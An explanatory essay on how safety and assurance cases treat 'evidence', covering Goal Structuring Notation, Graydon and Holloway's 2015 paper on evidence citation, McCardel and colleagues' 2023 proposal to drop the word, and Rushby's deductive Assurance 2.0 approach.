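# Patrick Graydon and C. Michael Holloway on what counts as evidence in a safety argument

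## Safety cases and the usual view of evidence

A safety case is an organised argument, with evidence behind it, for believing that people can use a system safely enough for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. Engineers and operators write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, often because a regulator will not let the system run without one. An assurance case is the same kind of argument, but it can be about any property, such as security.

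The practice spread in Britain as lawmakers stopped trying to write a rule for every machine. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* traces the history. Nuclear licensing required safety cases from 1965, and the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 replaced piecemeal rules with general goals. Offshore oil followed in 1992, after an inquiry into the explosion and fires that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform. Operators now have to show that their systems are safe, and following a rulebook is not enough. A poorly prepared safety case can lead to deaths. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 in Afghanistan, concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented it.

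The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case in Defence Standard 00-056 as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The Ministry repeats the definition in its current guidance to project teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, has also adopted it.

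It is much less clear what the "body of evidence" consists of. Few widely referenced works on safety cases define "evidence", as Patrick J. Graydon and C. Michael Holloway pointed out in *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass* (2015). Both worked at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia on how to justify trusting software that lives depend on. They object that the usual view groups unlike things together, and they offer a model for citing evidence. *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* (2023), by McCardel, Holloway and colleagues, proposes keeping the word out of careful argument altogether. The usual view is respectable, though, and the standards that engineers follow embody it.

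### Who writes a safety case and who reviews it

In British defence work, a contractor often writes and maintains the safety case, but one member of the project team with formal responsibility for safety owns it. ASEMS warns contractors against writing it in isolation from the people who will use the equipment. The project's safety committee reviews the safety case, as do an independent safety auditor, if the project has appointed one, and any regulator or certifier whose approval the system needs. In civil aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer, maintenance organisation and airline each argue for the safety of their own part.

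The documents can range from a few pages to the files behind a nuclear licence. Under the Ministry's procedure, officials approve a safety case report, which summarises the argument and the evidence at a given date. They cannot approve the body of evidence itself, which may include facts, history, analysis, test results and expert judgement, and need not be in one place. Anyone who signs the report therefore relies on other people being able to find and check the evidence.

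### An argument drawn as a diagram

Engineers often draw the argument. In the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, a claim is a "goal" and goes in a rectangle. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, explains a step of reasoning. A reference to evidence is a "solution" and goes in a circle. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Software Evidence*, drew an example for the control system of an industrial press, a machine that can trap its operator's hand. One branch runs as follows:

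- Goal: the logic of the control system is free of faults.
  - Strategy: show the absence of every software hazard that the engineers have identified.
    - Goal: the press closes unintentionally only if a component fails.
      - Solution: fault tree results for a hand trapped through a command error.
      - Solution: results of tests directed at the hazard.

A fault tree is a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a hazard. Analysts start from the hazard and work downwards, asking at each level what could have caused the event above. They then read off the tree's "cut sets", the combinations of events that are enough to produce the hazard. If every cut set for the trapped hand includes a broken component, that is a good reason to believe the press will not close by itself while its parts are working. The writer stops giving reasons here and refers the reader to a report, and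 this stopping point is an evidence citation.

GSN's designers borrowed from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) distinguished the data a person appeals to, the claim they want others to accept, and the warrant that justifies the step from data to claim. Here the data are the cut sets, and the claim is that only a component failure can close the press unintentionally. The warrant, which is not shown in the diagram, would be something like "a competently built fault tree leaves out no way for the hazard to arise".

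### Evidence as a set of items

On the usual view, evidence is the set of items at the foot of the argument that the circles refer to. The current GSN standard, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), follows this view closely. It defines a solution as a reference to an evidence item and adds that solutions make no claim. The text of a goal must be a sentence, which can be true or false, while the text of a solution must be a noun phrase, such as "Fault Tree for Hazard H1". In the core notation, a support arrow may run from a goal to a solution, but none may run from a solution to anything else. The glossary defines evidence broadly, as information or objective artefacts offered in support of a claim.

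The usual view has much to recommend it. A writer who gave reasons for every reason would never finish, and this view ends the argument at something a reader can inspect. A reader can check that the fault tree report exists. It has an author, a date and a version number, and the Ministry of Defence requires configuration control, meaning a record of every version and change, for safety case documents. When analysts reissue the fault tree, a safety engineer can follow the arrows upwards from that circle and find every claim that relied on the old version.

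Lists are also useful before any evidence exists. Weaver and colleagues recommend drawing the goal structure while engineers are still designing the system, because the empty places at the bottom then show which tests and analyses will be needed. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises writers to fill these places by citing the relevant section of a report rather than the whole report. Where several items support one goal, it suggests adding a layer of goals, with one item under each, to make clear what each item contributes.

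Civil aviation has taken the approach furthest. DO-178C, the standard used to approve software in civil aircraft, lists "data items" for the developer to produce. In *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, a talk given in May, five months before the paper with Graydon, Holloway (2015) sorted these items into four groups, which are not part of the standard. Developers can leave out some items for level D software, whose failure would matter least among the levels in the talk.

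| Group | Data items | Not required at level D |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Certification, development, verification, configuration management, quality assurance | – |
| Standards | Requirements, design, code | All three |
| Artifacts | Requirements data, design description, source code, executable object code, trace data, parameter data item file | Source code |
| Results and reports | Verification cases and procedures, verification results, environment configuration index, software configuration index, problem reports, configuration management records, quality assurance records, accomplishment summary | – |

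Holloway told the audience that these 22 items constitute "the evidence" from which somebody determines whether the developer has met the standard's objectives. Developers may package the items as they like, but each should be unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable. Information is verifiable if a person or a tool can check it for correctness, and traceable if someone can determine where its components came from. An assessor can check all of these qualities except completeness, which depends on which requirements are relevant, without knowing which claim the item is meant to support. This makes auditing possible on a large scale. An assessor with a list of 22 items can tell at once if one is missing, which is hard to do with an essay.

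Holloway and Johnson (2009), in *Towards a Comprehensive Consideration of Epistemic Questions in Software System Safety*, acknowledged that software-based systems had an exceptionally good safety record. They thought a strong case could be made that no technology had done more for safety in commercial aviation. But the record doesn't show how much the standards' lists of required documents contributed. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, observed that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what working would mean. Aircraft with software approved under these standards have flown safely, but nobody knows whether they would have flown less safely with half the documents.

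### How much does a full set of items prove?

Holloway had been asking that kind of question for years with Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow. Their 2009 paper starts from the difference between a system being safe and people knowing that it is safe. A system may be safe without anyone knowing it, or unsafe while people believe it is safe. For a system on which lives depend, they wanted people to be sure "beyond a reasonable doubt", or surer still, that accidents will be acceptably rare. They compared engineers' disputes over software safety to a jury trying to decide guilt before it has settled whether the defendant was at the scene, and they set out to identify the smaller questions that engineers needed to settle first.

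In *Reducing Our Ignorance*, Holloway and Johnson list 21 questions. Some concern accidents, such as how investigators know that they have found every relevant factor. Others concern systems not yet in service, such as how developers learn about the environment their system will operate in. The last is how much confidence people should attach to the satisfaction of a standard. Holloway and Johnson wrote that, for any particular standard, one could find well-known and respected people who would answer "none at all", and equally respected people who would answer "beyond a reasonable doubt". These experts can all read the same list of required items, so their disagreement must be about what the items establish.

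In the 2015 talk, Holloway used Toulmin's terms to say that current practice seemed to emphasise producing evidence while leaving the warrants mostly implicit. If no one states why the data for level A, the most demanding level, should be sufficient, it is hard to know which items matter most, or which a developer could change or drop without harm. Holloway concluded that evidence is always necessary but never sufficient. NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration were funding a project, Explicate '78, to work out the argument implicit in DO-178C and write it down as an assurance case.

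British military aviation has had the same trouble with safety cases proper. The Military Aviation Authority found that they were too often just a store of safety evidence, with nothing connecting the contents to the claim of safety. Haddon-Cave called the result "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper".

None of this refutes the usual view. Its holders can agree that reports prove nothing without an argument, and Weaver and colleagues did, saying that an argument needs evidence to support it and evidence needs an argument to explain it. The harder problem is how an item at the bottom of the diagram can support the claim above it. A premise has to be true or false, and a fault tree report is a document, which is neither, so it cannot be a premise.

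### Source data and evidence assertions

Linling Sun and Tim Kelly, both of the University of York, gave the most careful account of evidence under the usual view. *Elaborating the Concept of Evidence in Safety Cases* (Sun and Kelly, 2012) compares how different disciplines understand evidence and proposes a model that divides an item of evidence into source data and evidence assertions, the minimal statements that can be drawn from that data. Sun also had a practical reason for studying evidence. In *Establishing Confidence in Safety Assessment Evidence*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Kelly, Sun (2012) reported that engineers were using safety assessment models as important items of evidence although the models had become complicated and obscure, and that engineers had too little guidance on how to evaluate them.

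Separating source data from evidence assertions connects the evidence to the argument. Engineers can still store, number and audit the source data, so the list keeps its advantages. The evidence assertion is a sentence, so it can serve as a premise. The writer must also state what each item is there to show, because one report can yield several assertions. The 2021 GSN standard, which also uses the term "evidence assertion", gives an example based on a single fault tree analysis. The writer draws one assertion from the analysis's conclusions, that the failure rate for a certain hazard is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure in 100,000 hours, and another from its introduction, that the analysts followed the company's standard for hazard analysis. Both support the claim that the system meets its failure rate requirement. A circle labelled only "Fault Tree Analysis" would not show that the argument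 uses the report in two ways.

It also lets a reviewer say exactly what is in doubt. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, distinguishes reasons why a claim can't be true from reasons why an evidence assertion would be wrong. A newly discovered hazard counts against the claim that the system is safe, even if every report in the file is accurate. If someone miscopied the failure rate from the fault tree, that counts against the assertion, but the system may still be safe. The hazard may require redesigning the system, while the copying mistake may only require correcting a number.

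An evidence assertion should be minimal, but it is easy to claim too much. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group explains that an evidence assertion is about the evidence, whereas higher claims are about the system. Yet its own example, that the failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, is about the system. The minimal statement would be that the analysis *gives* a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which anyone can confirm by opening the report. To accept that as the actual rate, a reader must also believe that the analysts missed no important combination of failures and that their figures for each component hold in service. These background beliefs can be false even when the report is in perfect order. An engineer who writes that the failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour assumes them without stating them, in the part of the diagram where a reviewer is least likely to look for an argument.

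## The 2015 paper on three things called evidence

Engineers decide to stop arguing and cite something before they draw an evidence assertion from a report. In a paper presented in October 2015 at a conference on system safety and cyber security in Bristol, Graydon and Holloway examined what engineers cite at that point and how they should decide where to stop. Definitions of evidence are rare, but the examples in widely used works are similar, so there is rough agreement about what belongs at the bottom of an argument. But these examples seem to include three kinds of thing: processes for finding things out, the information those processes produce, and relevant documents.

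Published diagrams show the mixture. Graydon's *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (2014) reproduces an example from the 2011 GSN standard in which one circle is labelled "Formal Verification" and another "Fault Tree Analysis". Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a design or program, is something people do. "Fault tree analysis" could mean the work or its result. A circle in Tim Kelly's 1998 thesis is labelled "Fault Tree for Hazard H1", which is either information or the document that holds it. Adelard, which makes software for drawing safety cases, tells users that a solution refers to evidence and usually links to the report containing it, so the evidence is what's inside the document. Even the 2021 GSN standard's definition of evidence covers both the report and its contents.

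### Testing, results and report

Suppose engineers run an industrial press through 10,000 cycles and record no case of it closing without a command. Their safety argument claims that the control system will not close the press unintentionally, and the circle under that claim reads "Hazard testing". The label could refer to the testing, the results or the report. Each supports a different claim, and any one could be false while the other two are true.

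| What the circle refers to | Claim it supports | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The testing | The engineers tried the sequences of commands that operators use | They left out the sequences for clearing a jam |
| The results | The press never closed without a command in 10,000 cycles | A faulty sensor missed one closure |
| The report | The report gives the results that the test rig logged | The author copied figures from tests of an earlier software version |

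Even to check the claim about the report, an auditor has to do more than confirm that the report exists and carries the right signature. The remedies also differ, since a copying mistake needs a correction while a missing sequence needs new tests, which might show that the press is dangerous.

If the press closed unintentionally in 3 of every 10,000 cycles on average, the chance of 10,000 clean cycles would be 0.9997 to the power of 10,000, or about 5%. After 10,000 clean cycles, an engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. But this holds only if the engineers drew the cycles independently and at random from an operational profile, a description of how often each sequence occurs in service. Goodenough uses this condition as an example of what can undermine an evidence assertion, because someone who is not satisfied with how the engineers selected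 the tests will be less confident that the selection was random. If the selection was not random, the report of 10,000 clean cycles may still be accurate, but nobody can calculate a failure rate in service from it.

### Replacing evidence with more argument

A reviewer with such doubts could ask the engineers to take out the citation and argue for the claim instead. Graydon and Holloway observe that this is always possible, because further argument could replace any item of evidence. For the press, the replacement might look like this:

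- Goal: the press never closed without a command in 10,000 representative cycles.
  - Goal: the engineers selected the cycles at random from a profile of normal use.
    - Solution: selection procedure and operational profile.
  - Goal: the sensors would have registered every closure.
    - Solution: calibration certificate.
  - Goal: nobody lost or altered results between the test rig and the report.
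    - Solution: audit of the test log.

This is better, since a reviewer can now see three assumptions that the words "Hazard testing" hid. But there are now three circles instead of one, and each raises the same question. "Calibration certificate" could mean the work of calibrating the sensors, the finding that they read correctly, or a sheet of paper. The technician presumably compared the sensors with a reference instrument, and a persistent reviewer could ask for an argument about that instrument.

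Safety engineers have taken this kind of questioning surprisingly far. Graydon reproduces part of an argument about an insulin pump that he and three colleagues published in 2011. To show that readers can trust the pump's design document, the argument addresses the possibility that a fault in the word processor damaged it. The argument ends with the statement that there are no field reports of deficiencies in the word processor, but one could still ask who collects such reports. Graydon notes that even a mathematical proof checked by a machine might be wrong if the checking program is faulty or somebody used it improperly.

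Graydon and Holloway looked for guidance in normative models of informal argument, which describe how people ought to reason when they are not constructing formal proofs. They found no clear advice on when to cite evidence and when to argue in more detail. Toulmin's scheme shows why, since it defines "data" by the role a statement plays in one step of an argument. "The sensors work" is data while it supports the test results, but it becomes a claim as soon as somebody challenges it. The scheme doesn't specify when further challenges become unreasonable.

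If engineers stop too early, a reviewer may never learn that the tests left out clearing jams. Stopping too late can also cause the reviewer to miss this gap, because the available hours may be spent on word processors.

### How courts decide where to stop

Graydon and Holloway point to law as a discipline that handles the problem with its own practical epistemology, a set of working rules about what people in the field may accept as grounds for belief. Courts need such rules because a trial has to end. In US federal courts, for example, Rule 901 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (United States Code, 2011) requires anyone who offers an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that "the item is what the proponent claims it is". The rule's examples of sufficient evidence include testimony from a witness with knowledge of the item, and evidence that describes a process or system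 and shows that it produces an accurate result.

Suppose the press injures someone and its manufacturer offers the test report in court. An engineer who ran the tests can testify that this is the report on them, which can be enough to authenticate it. Rule 901 does not require an argument about the word processor. The jury may still disbelieve the results, because a genuine report can be wrong. On the rule's wording, the burden also depends on what the manufacturer claims the item is. Showing that a document is the company's test report takes less than showing that it is an accurate record of 10,000 cycles. A safety engineer who writes only "Hazard testing" has not specified which kind of claim is being made.

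These stopping points are rules that people made, not facts about the nature of evidence. Congress enacted the rules in 1975, and both Congress and the Supreme Court have amended them since, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024). McCardel and colleagues think that people use the word "evidence" without any commonly accepted limits, but they allow that law may be an exception, at least within a single legal system.

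The courts' rules would not transfer easily to engineering. In a trial, an opposing party has a strong reason to attack a weak exhibit. A safety case often has no such opponent, and if the reviewer doesn't ask how the engineers chose their tests, perhaps nobody will. Courts also deal mostly with what has already happened, whereas a safety case has to support a prediction about years of use. But engineering could borrow the practice of agreeing in advance, for a particular field, how much support an item needs.

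*Ethical Assurance* (2021), a proposal for assurance cases about data-driven technologies, borrows more directly from law, adapting the ideas of relevance, materiality and admissibility. A relevant item that would not affect the outcome is not material, so nobody needs to consider it, which would probably rule out the word processor. Whether an item counts as evidence also depends on whether the recipient judges that it supports a reasonable inference. This gives writers a usable rule for when to stop, but a weak one, because a safety case may have several reviewers who are not all satisfied by the same evidence. The rule also lets writers stop sooner when the reviewer is less demanding.

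Civil aviation has its own stopping rule, the list of data items in DO-178C. Holloway spent the last third of the May 2015 talk on the "grave dangers" of emphasising evidence over argument. His concern was the unstated reasoning that should connect such items to the claim they are meant to support. The October paper adds that the reasons for accepting each item also go unstated.

Holloway's conclusion that evidence is "always necessary but never sufficient" is compatible with the idea that argument could replace any item of evidence. Engineers can replace any particular citation with an argument, as with the press, but that argument will end in citations of its own.

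### A model for citing evidence

Graydon and Holloway identify goals for a theory of evidence in safety arguments and for a practical epistemology for safety arguments, comparable to the one lawyers have. They then propose a model of evidence citation that advances these goals and present a related extension to GSN. NASA's public record of the paper contains only an abstract, which doesn't list the goals or explain how the model and the extension work.

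Sun and Kelly had earlier proposed a model of evidence. Graydon and Holloway's abstract shows that they modelled the citing of evidence instead. For the press, a reader needs to know whether "Hazard testing" refers to the testing, the results or the report, and why the writer thought it reasonable to stop the argument there. The reader can't reliably learn either from a circle with a noun phrase in it.

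### Assumptions hidden in context

In a 2014 paper, Graydon had found a similar weakness in another part of GSN. A "context" element links a short phrase in the argument to details elsewhere. In the 2011 standard's example, a context element that reads "Control System Definition" is attached to the goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate". Graydon considered three ways to read it. The writer may be claiming that the system in operation matches the definition, in which case somebody must check the claim. The writer may only be identifying which system the argument is about, which is not a claim that could be true or false. Or the element may only point to a document where readers can find details, in which case nobody can determine its effect on the argument, because readers could look up anything in the document.

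The 2011 standard forbids using context to support a claim, but the insulin pump argument depended on context for support. Its writers argued that the pump was safe by addressing each hazard in turn: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction. They attached a context element, "List of credible hazards", to this step. The reasoning fails if the list is incomplete, yet no goal in that part of the argument claimed it was complete. The writers meant a separate argument about confidence to deal with this, but a reader who relied on the standard's definition of context would have had no reason to look for one.

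Graydon imagined two people reviewing different parts of such an argument. Reviewer A takes the hazard list as an explanation of a term and sees nothing to check. Reviewer B takes it as a claim that the list is complete and assumes that somebody has already checked it. Neither checks the list, and the system goes into service with a serious hazard unaddressed. The conflicting definitions make this mistake easy, but it is hard to say how often reviewers make it because, as Graydon acknowledged, few examples of context had been published.

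Context can also hide what an item of evidence depends on. In Kelly's example, the circle for the fault tree has a context element that refers to a failure modes and effects analysis, a study of how each component can fail and what would happen if it did. The fault tree takes its failure rates from that study, so an error in the study would carry over to the tree. Graydon would replace the context element with an argument about where the fault tree came from and how its origin affects confidence in it.

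Graydon's general remedy was to use context only to explain terms. Each context element would have a fixed form, such as "Insulin pump: the device described in the pump design document, as shipped to wholesalers". Reviewers would judge the argument as though the explanation replaced the term. Anything that could be false would have to appear elsewhere, usually as a goal with its own support, so the revised pump argument gains the goal "Hazard log contains all credible hazards". Diagrams would become wordier, but Graydon thought this acceptable for the sake of clarity.

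Graydon also recognised that the change would fail if people chose not to adopt it. If a writer has not adopted it, a reviewer who finds a hazard list in a context element has to find out whether anyone has checked that the list is complete.

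## The 2023 paper on evidence as a shortened argument

An engineer who writes "Hazard testing" in a circle has not said what the testing is meant to show. Holloway returned to this problem in 2023 with six colleagues from the University of Glasgow, NASA Langley and the aircraft maker Joby Aviation. They start from the premise that evidence is always evidence *of* something. McCardel and colleagues use the example of a rock lying on the floor beyond a broken window. Depending on what someone wants to explain, they may take the rock as evidence that a rock broke the window or that a rock scratched the floor. "The rock is evidence" is therefore an incomplete claim.

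If X is evidence for a conclusion Y, then Y must be something that can be true or false. Evidence for a theory is evidence that the theory is true, and evidence for a course of action is evidence that the action is sensible. X must also be true or false if it is to serve as a premise, so the statement "there is a rock on the floor" can be a premise but the rock itself can't. Sun and Kelly similarly separated source data from evidence assertions. McCardel and colleagues go further and treat "X is evidence" as a shortened argument, in which X is one premise and Y is the conclusion. The speaker may not have stated Y, and there are often other unstated premises.

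These other premises are background beliefs. Two people can agree that the rock is on the floor and still disagree about whether this is evidence that a rock broke the window, because one of them thinks the rock was there before the window broke.

### The rock and the window

McCardel and colleagues suggest bringing out the background beliefs by imagining a smart, generally well-informed opponent who accepts X but denies Y, and asking what else this person might believe that would justify denying Y. If you hold a belief that contradicts the opponent's, you add it to the argument as a premise.

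The opponent might say that the rock was there before the window broke. You believe it wasn't, so you add B1. The opponent might then say that something else nearby, such as a brick, broke the window. You believe there was no such thing, so you add B2:

- X: A rock is lying on the floor, on the far side of the broken window.
- B1: It was not there before the window broke.
- B2: Nothing else nearby would have broken the window if somebody had thrown it.
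- Therefore, likely, Y: A rock broke the window.

Each added premise makes the argument stronger. There is no need to add that rocks can break windows, because the opponent already agrees.

### Keeping the concept and dropping the word

The authors object that the word "evidence" isn't neutral. People who call X evidence for Y usually imply that X is true. They also endorse the inference from X to Y, and they hint that Y is true, or at least more likely true than not, since otherwise they would have said "misleading evidence". An engineer who says "we have evidence that the press is safe" may therefore persuade a listener before either of them has looked at the tests.

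McCardel and colleagues propose a procedure with four steps:

1. State X as a sentence that can be true or false.
2. State Y in the same way.
3. Identify the background beliefs that a smart and well-informed opponent might dispute in order to accept X and deny Y.
4. Put all of these into a non-deductive argument, and choose a qualifier, such as "likely", that matches the support the premises give.

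Writers will rarely go through the steps once in order. They often have to weaken the conclusion when they see which premises they can defend.

One of the paper's examples is an aircraft functional hazard assessment, a study of how failures of an aircraft's functions could endanger it. The premise X is that engineers have carried out the assessment, and the conclusion Y is that they have identified the aircraft's hazards and described them adequately. An opponent could object that the team was inexperienced, that the design changed afterwards, or that the crew will not react as the team assumed. So the writer adds premises that suitable people followed standard practice, that they had an accurate description of the aircraft and its operation, that their assumptions about the crew are accurate, and that regulators have endorsed the process. With these premises, Y is "very likely". A circle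 labelled "Hazard assessment" would not show them, so an engineer who later changed the design would not see that the change had undermined the argument.

The word "evidence" appears nowhere in the finished arguments. The authors consider the concept crucial for reasoning about the world, but they end by hoping that the word will "rest in peace". They accept that people often understand each other well when they use it, so they aim their proposal at careful argument about matters of life and death. Engineers could hardly drop the word everywhere, since the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case requires a "body of evidence", but they can keep a file with that name and still write the argument in sentences.

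### A premise that claims too much

In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The rock argument is not valid, because somebody might have put the rock on the floor after the window broke, or thrown a brick and then taken it away. A writer could make the argument valid by adding a premise C: if X, B1 and B2 are all true, then a rock broke the window. But C rules out the missing brick without justification, so it is too strong.

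The paper has a similar example about a pilot called Jess, who holds the right licence, medical certificate and rating for the aircraft. Proving that Jess is fit to fly would require the premise that anyone with the right documents is fit. But a pilot whose documents are in order may have slept badly or taken antihistamines for a cold. McCardel and colleagues conclude that setting out an appeal to evidence as a deductive argument is generally a mistake. With the qualifier "very likely", even a reader who knows nothing about aviation can see that some risk remains.

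### Rushby's case for deductive reasoning

The main rival account comes from John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International. In *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby (2015) divided an argument into evidential steps, which lead from evidence to the lowest claims, and reasoning steps, which lead from those claims to the main one. In his account, reviewers weigh the evidence for each of the lowest claims and accept the claim if the weight passes some threshold. Every reasoning step should be deductive, so that all the uncertainty is in the assessment of evidence.

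The weight depends on how well the evidence E discriminates between the claim C being true and C being false. Rushby discusses several measures, including this one:

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

Here P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. If the rock had been on the floor for weeks, it would be there whether or not a rock broke the window, so the two probabilities would be about equal and the weight would be close to zero.

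Rushby also gave an example about software tests, using invented figures. In it, correct software passes the tests 98.5% of the time, but incorrect software passes 33.1% of the time, so a pass has a weight of only about 0.5. If the testers first become highly confident that the specification is testable, the pass rate for incorrect software falls to 13.3% and the weight rises to 0.76.

Rushby gave two reasons for wanting deductive steps above the evidence. The first is that safety cases are too big for anyone to take in as a whole, so reviewers have to check them one step at a time. To check a deductive step, they only need to ask whether the lower claims imply the higher one. If a writer admits a gap in a step, either the gap is insignificant and the writer could have called the step deductive, or something elsewhere in the argument deals with the gap and nobody can check the step on its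 own.

The second reason is that nobody can estimate the gap between a conclusion and claims that merely suggest it. There must be a missing premise that would make the step deductive. A writer who knows anything about that premise should add it, and otherwise cannot say how much doubt it leaves.

This second reason seems too strong. If past hazard assessments had overlooked a serious hazard in one aircraft in twenty, a reviewer would have some idea of the size of the gap without being able to name any missing hazard. Rushby could reply that this record belongs in the argument as evidence about how complete the assessment is, which is how Rushby later dealt with hazards.

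Rushby answered the objection that strictly deductive steps are very hard to construct by saying that assurance is hard, and that looser reasoning would only seem to simplify it. Writers can also choose their intermediate claims, as mathematicians choose lemmas to make a proof manageable.

### Indefeasibility and Assurance 2.0

Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, gave a further reason, taken from the theory of knowledge. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. It is, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a reason for her true belief, yet we would hesitate to say that she *knows* the time. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater, a claim that would leave her belief unjustified if she accepted it. A justified belief is indefeasible if it has no defeaters. People can't be certain that a belief has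 none, so Rushby's working standard is that we cannot imagine any new information that would change our minds. If a step's premises only suggest its conclusion, they leave room for a defeater, so an indefeasible argument needs deductive steps.

An argument that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list is deductive only if the list is complete. Rushby would have the writer claim that it is complete and support this with evidence about the method of analysis, how diligently the analysts applied it and how well it has worked in the past. In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), Graydon had already objected that rewording a hazard argument like this "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction" (in these debates, induction usually means non-deductive reasoning). Rushby agrees that the doubt moves, and says that is his aim. The writer can now say of the stated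 assumptions that "this is where we make our stand", and reviewers know what to challenge. The insulin pump argument supports Rushby, since Graydon's own repair was to add a claim that the hazard list was complete.

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, of Adelard and City, University of London, developed these ideas into a framework for writing and assessing assurance cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, asked for reasoning "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", so that doubts "have nowhere to hide". While a project is under way, a writer can fill a gap with an unsupported claim that something is missing, and this claim stays in the diagram as a reminder. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, were stricter and held that a non-deductive step is either fallacious or missing a claim. Some doubts may remain, provided the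 engineers have identified them and are confident they would not change the decision.

In the 2024 version, writers normally use evidence in two steps, first stating what somebody measured and then arguing for something useful. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger of merging these steps with American aircraft in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to suggest putting more armour on the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that planes hit heavily in the engines had not come back, and advised putting the armour where the returning planes had fewer holes. In the 2023 paper's terms, the mistake was the false background belief that returning planes were typical of all planes.

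### How far the two sides disagree

Both sides hold that evidence does not guarantee what it supports. Rushby says we cannot expect evidence to prove a claim, and that the overall argument remains inductive even if all the reasoning steps are deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, add that indefeasible assurance "does not amount to certainty". If a deductively valid argument rests on 20 independent premises, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is about 82%.

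Rushby's 2015 scheme would not require premise C either. The step from the rock to the conclusion would be an evidential step, with B1 and B2 as assumptions, and evidential steps need not be deductive. McCardel and colleagues do not rule out deductive steps higher up. The appendix to their paper includes an argument that a piece of software meets its safety objectives because it satisfies the system requirements allocated to it, which include whatever is needed to ensure the safety objectives. They leave readers to decide whether this argument is deductive. It looks deductive, and it is the kind of step Rushby wants.

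Assurance 2.0 is harder to reconcile with the 2023 paper. The step from a claim about what was measured to a useful claim normally counts as a reasoning step, so it should be deductive. "There is a rock on the floor, so a rock broke the window" would be such a step. Yet in their 2025 report Bloomfield and Rushby ask assessors to estimate how probable the useful claim is given the measured one. If the step were deductive, that probability would be 1 whenever its stated conditions held. Some of the uncertainty about evidence therefore remains in a step that is supposed to be deductive.

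In practice, the disagreement is about whether a writer should show doubt in a qualifier next to the conclusion or in a separate premise. A qualifier can hide a gap that the writer could have named. But once reviewers have accepted a premise as settled, later readers may forget that it was only probable. For hazards, the separate premise is better because "the list is complete" gives reviewers something to investigate. For Jess, it would achieve little because the premise needed, that nothing makes Jess unfit to fly today, is almost the conclusion itself. The qualifier "very likely" is more honest in that case.

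### Does formal logic help?

Rushby had earlier proposed translating parts of safety arguments into symbols so that a computer could check them. In the 2015 survey, Graydon asked whether the benefits of formalising assurance arguments outweigh the drawbacks. Some of the twenty papers surveyed claimed or speculated about benefits, but none offered substantial empirical evidence. Graydon concluded that it was unclear whether formal logic improved the arguments at all. Graydon looked at only the first sixty results when a search returned many, so the survey was not exhaustive, but it should have caught the main proposals.

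A computer can find errors in the form of an argument, but it cannot check what the words mean. In Graydon's example, a program is given the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, and it derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. Errors of meaning seem to be the greater problem in practice. Greenwell, Holloway and colleagues reviewed three real safety arguments in 2006 and found 45 fallacies, including 16 cases of using the wrong reasons for a claim and 10 of ambiguous language. Graydon noted that none of the kinds of fallacy they found was strictly formal. Formal notation may also do harm by excluding managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who cannot read it.

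This counts less against Assurance 2.0 than it might seem, because an argument can be deductive in plain English, and Bloomfield and Rushby write their claims in ordinary language. Their software checks that the parts of an argument connect properly, and people judge whether each step holds. But it is still an empirical question whether insisting on deductive steps leads to better safety arguments. Graydon suggested experiments on formal arguments, such as comparing how quickly and well people from different professions understand formal and informal versions of the same argument. Of the authors in the survey, Graydon credited only Rushby with admitting that the benefit was a hypothesis that needed testing.

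### The opponent and the stopping problem

Imagining a well-informed opponent helps writers decide when to stop arguing and cite something, but does not fully settle it. They can leave out whatever the opponent would accept, so they should not normally need to argue about the word processor.

The procedure has no rule for deciding which objections need a premise and which can be left to the qualifier, and McCardel and colleagues concede that there is no precise way to identify the relevant background beliefs. Anyone who knows about flying might ask whether Jess has slept. The authors mention tiredness and antihistamines in a footnote, but the three background beliefs in their argument concern only what the licence, medical certificate and rating cover. Other objections are left to the phrase "very likely", just as the missing brick is left to "likely". The new premises need support too. An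 opponent could dispute whether suitable people carried out the hazard assessment, and the writer would have to start again. The authors say that good practice means digging deeper than the first layer of evidence, but they leave what this involves to future papers.

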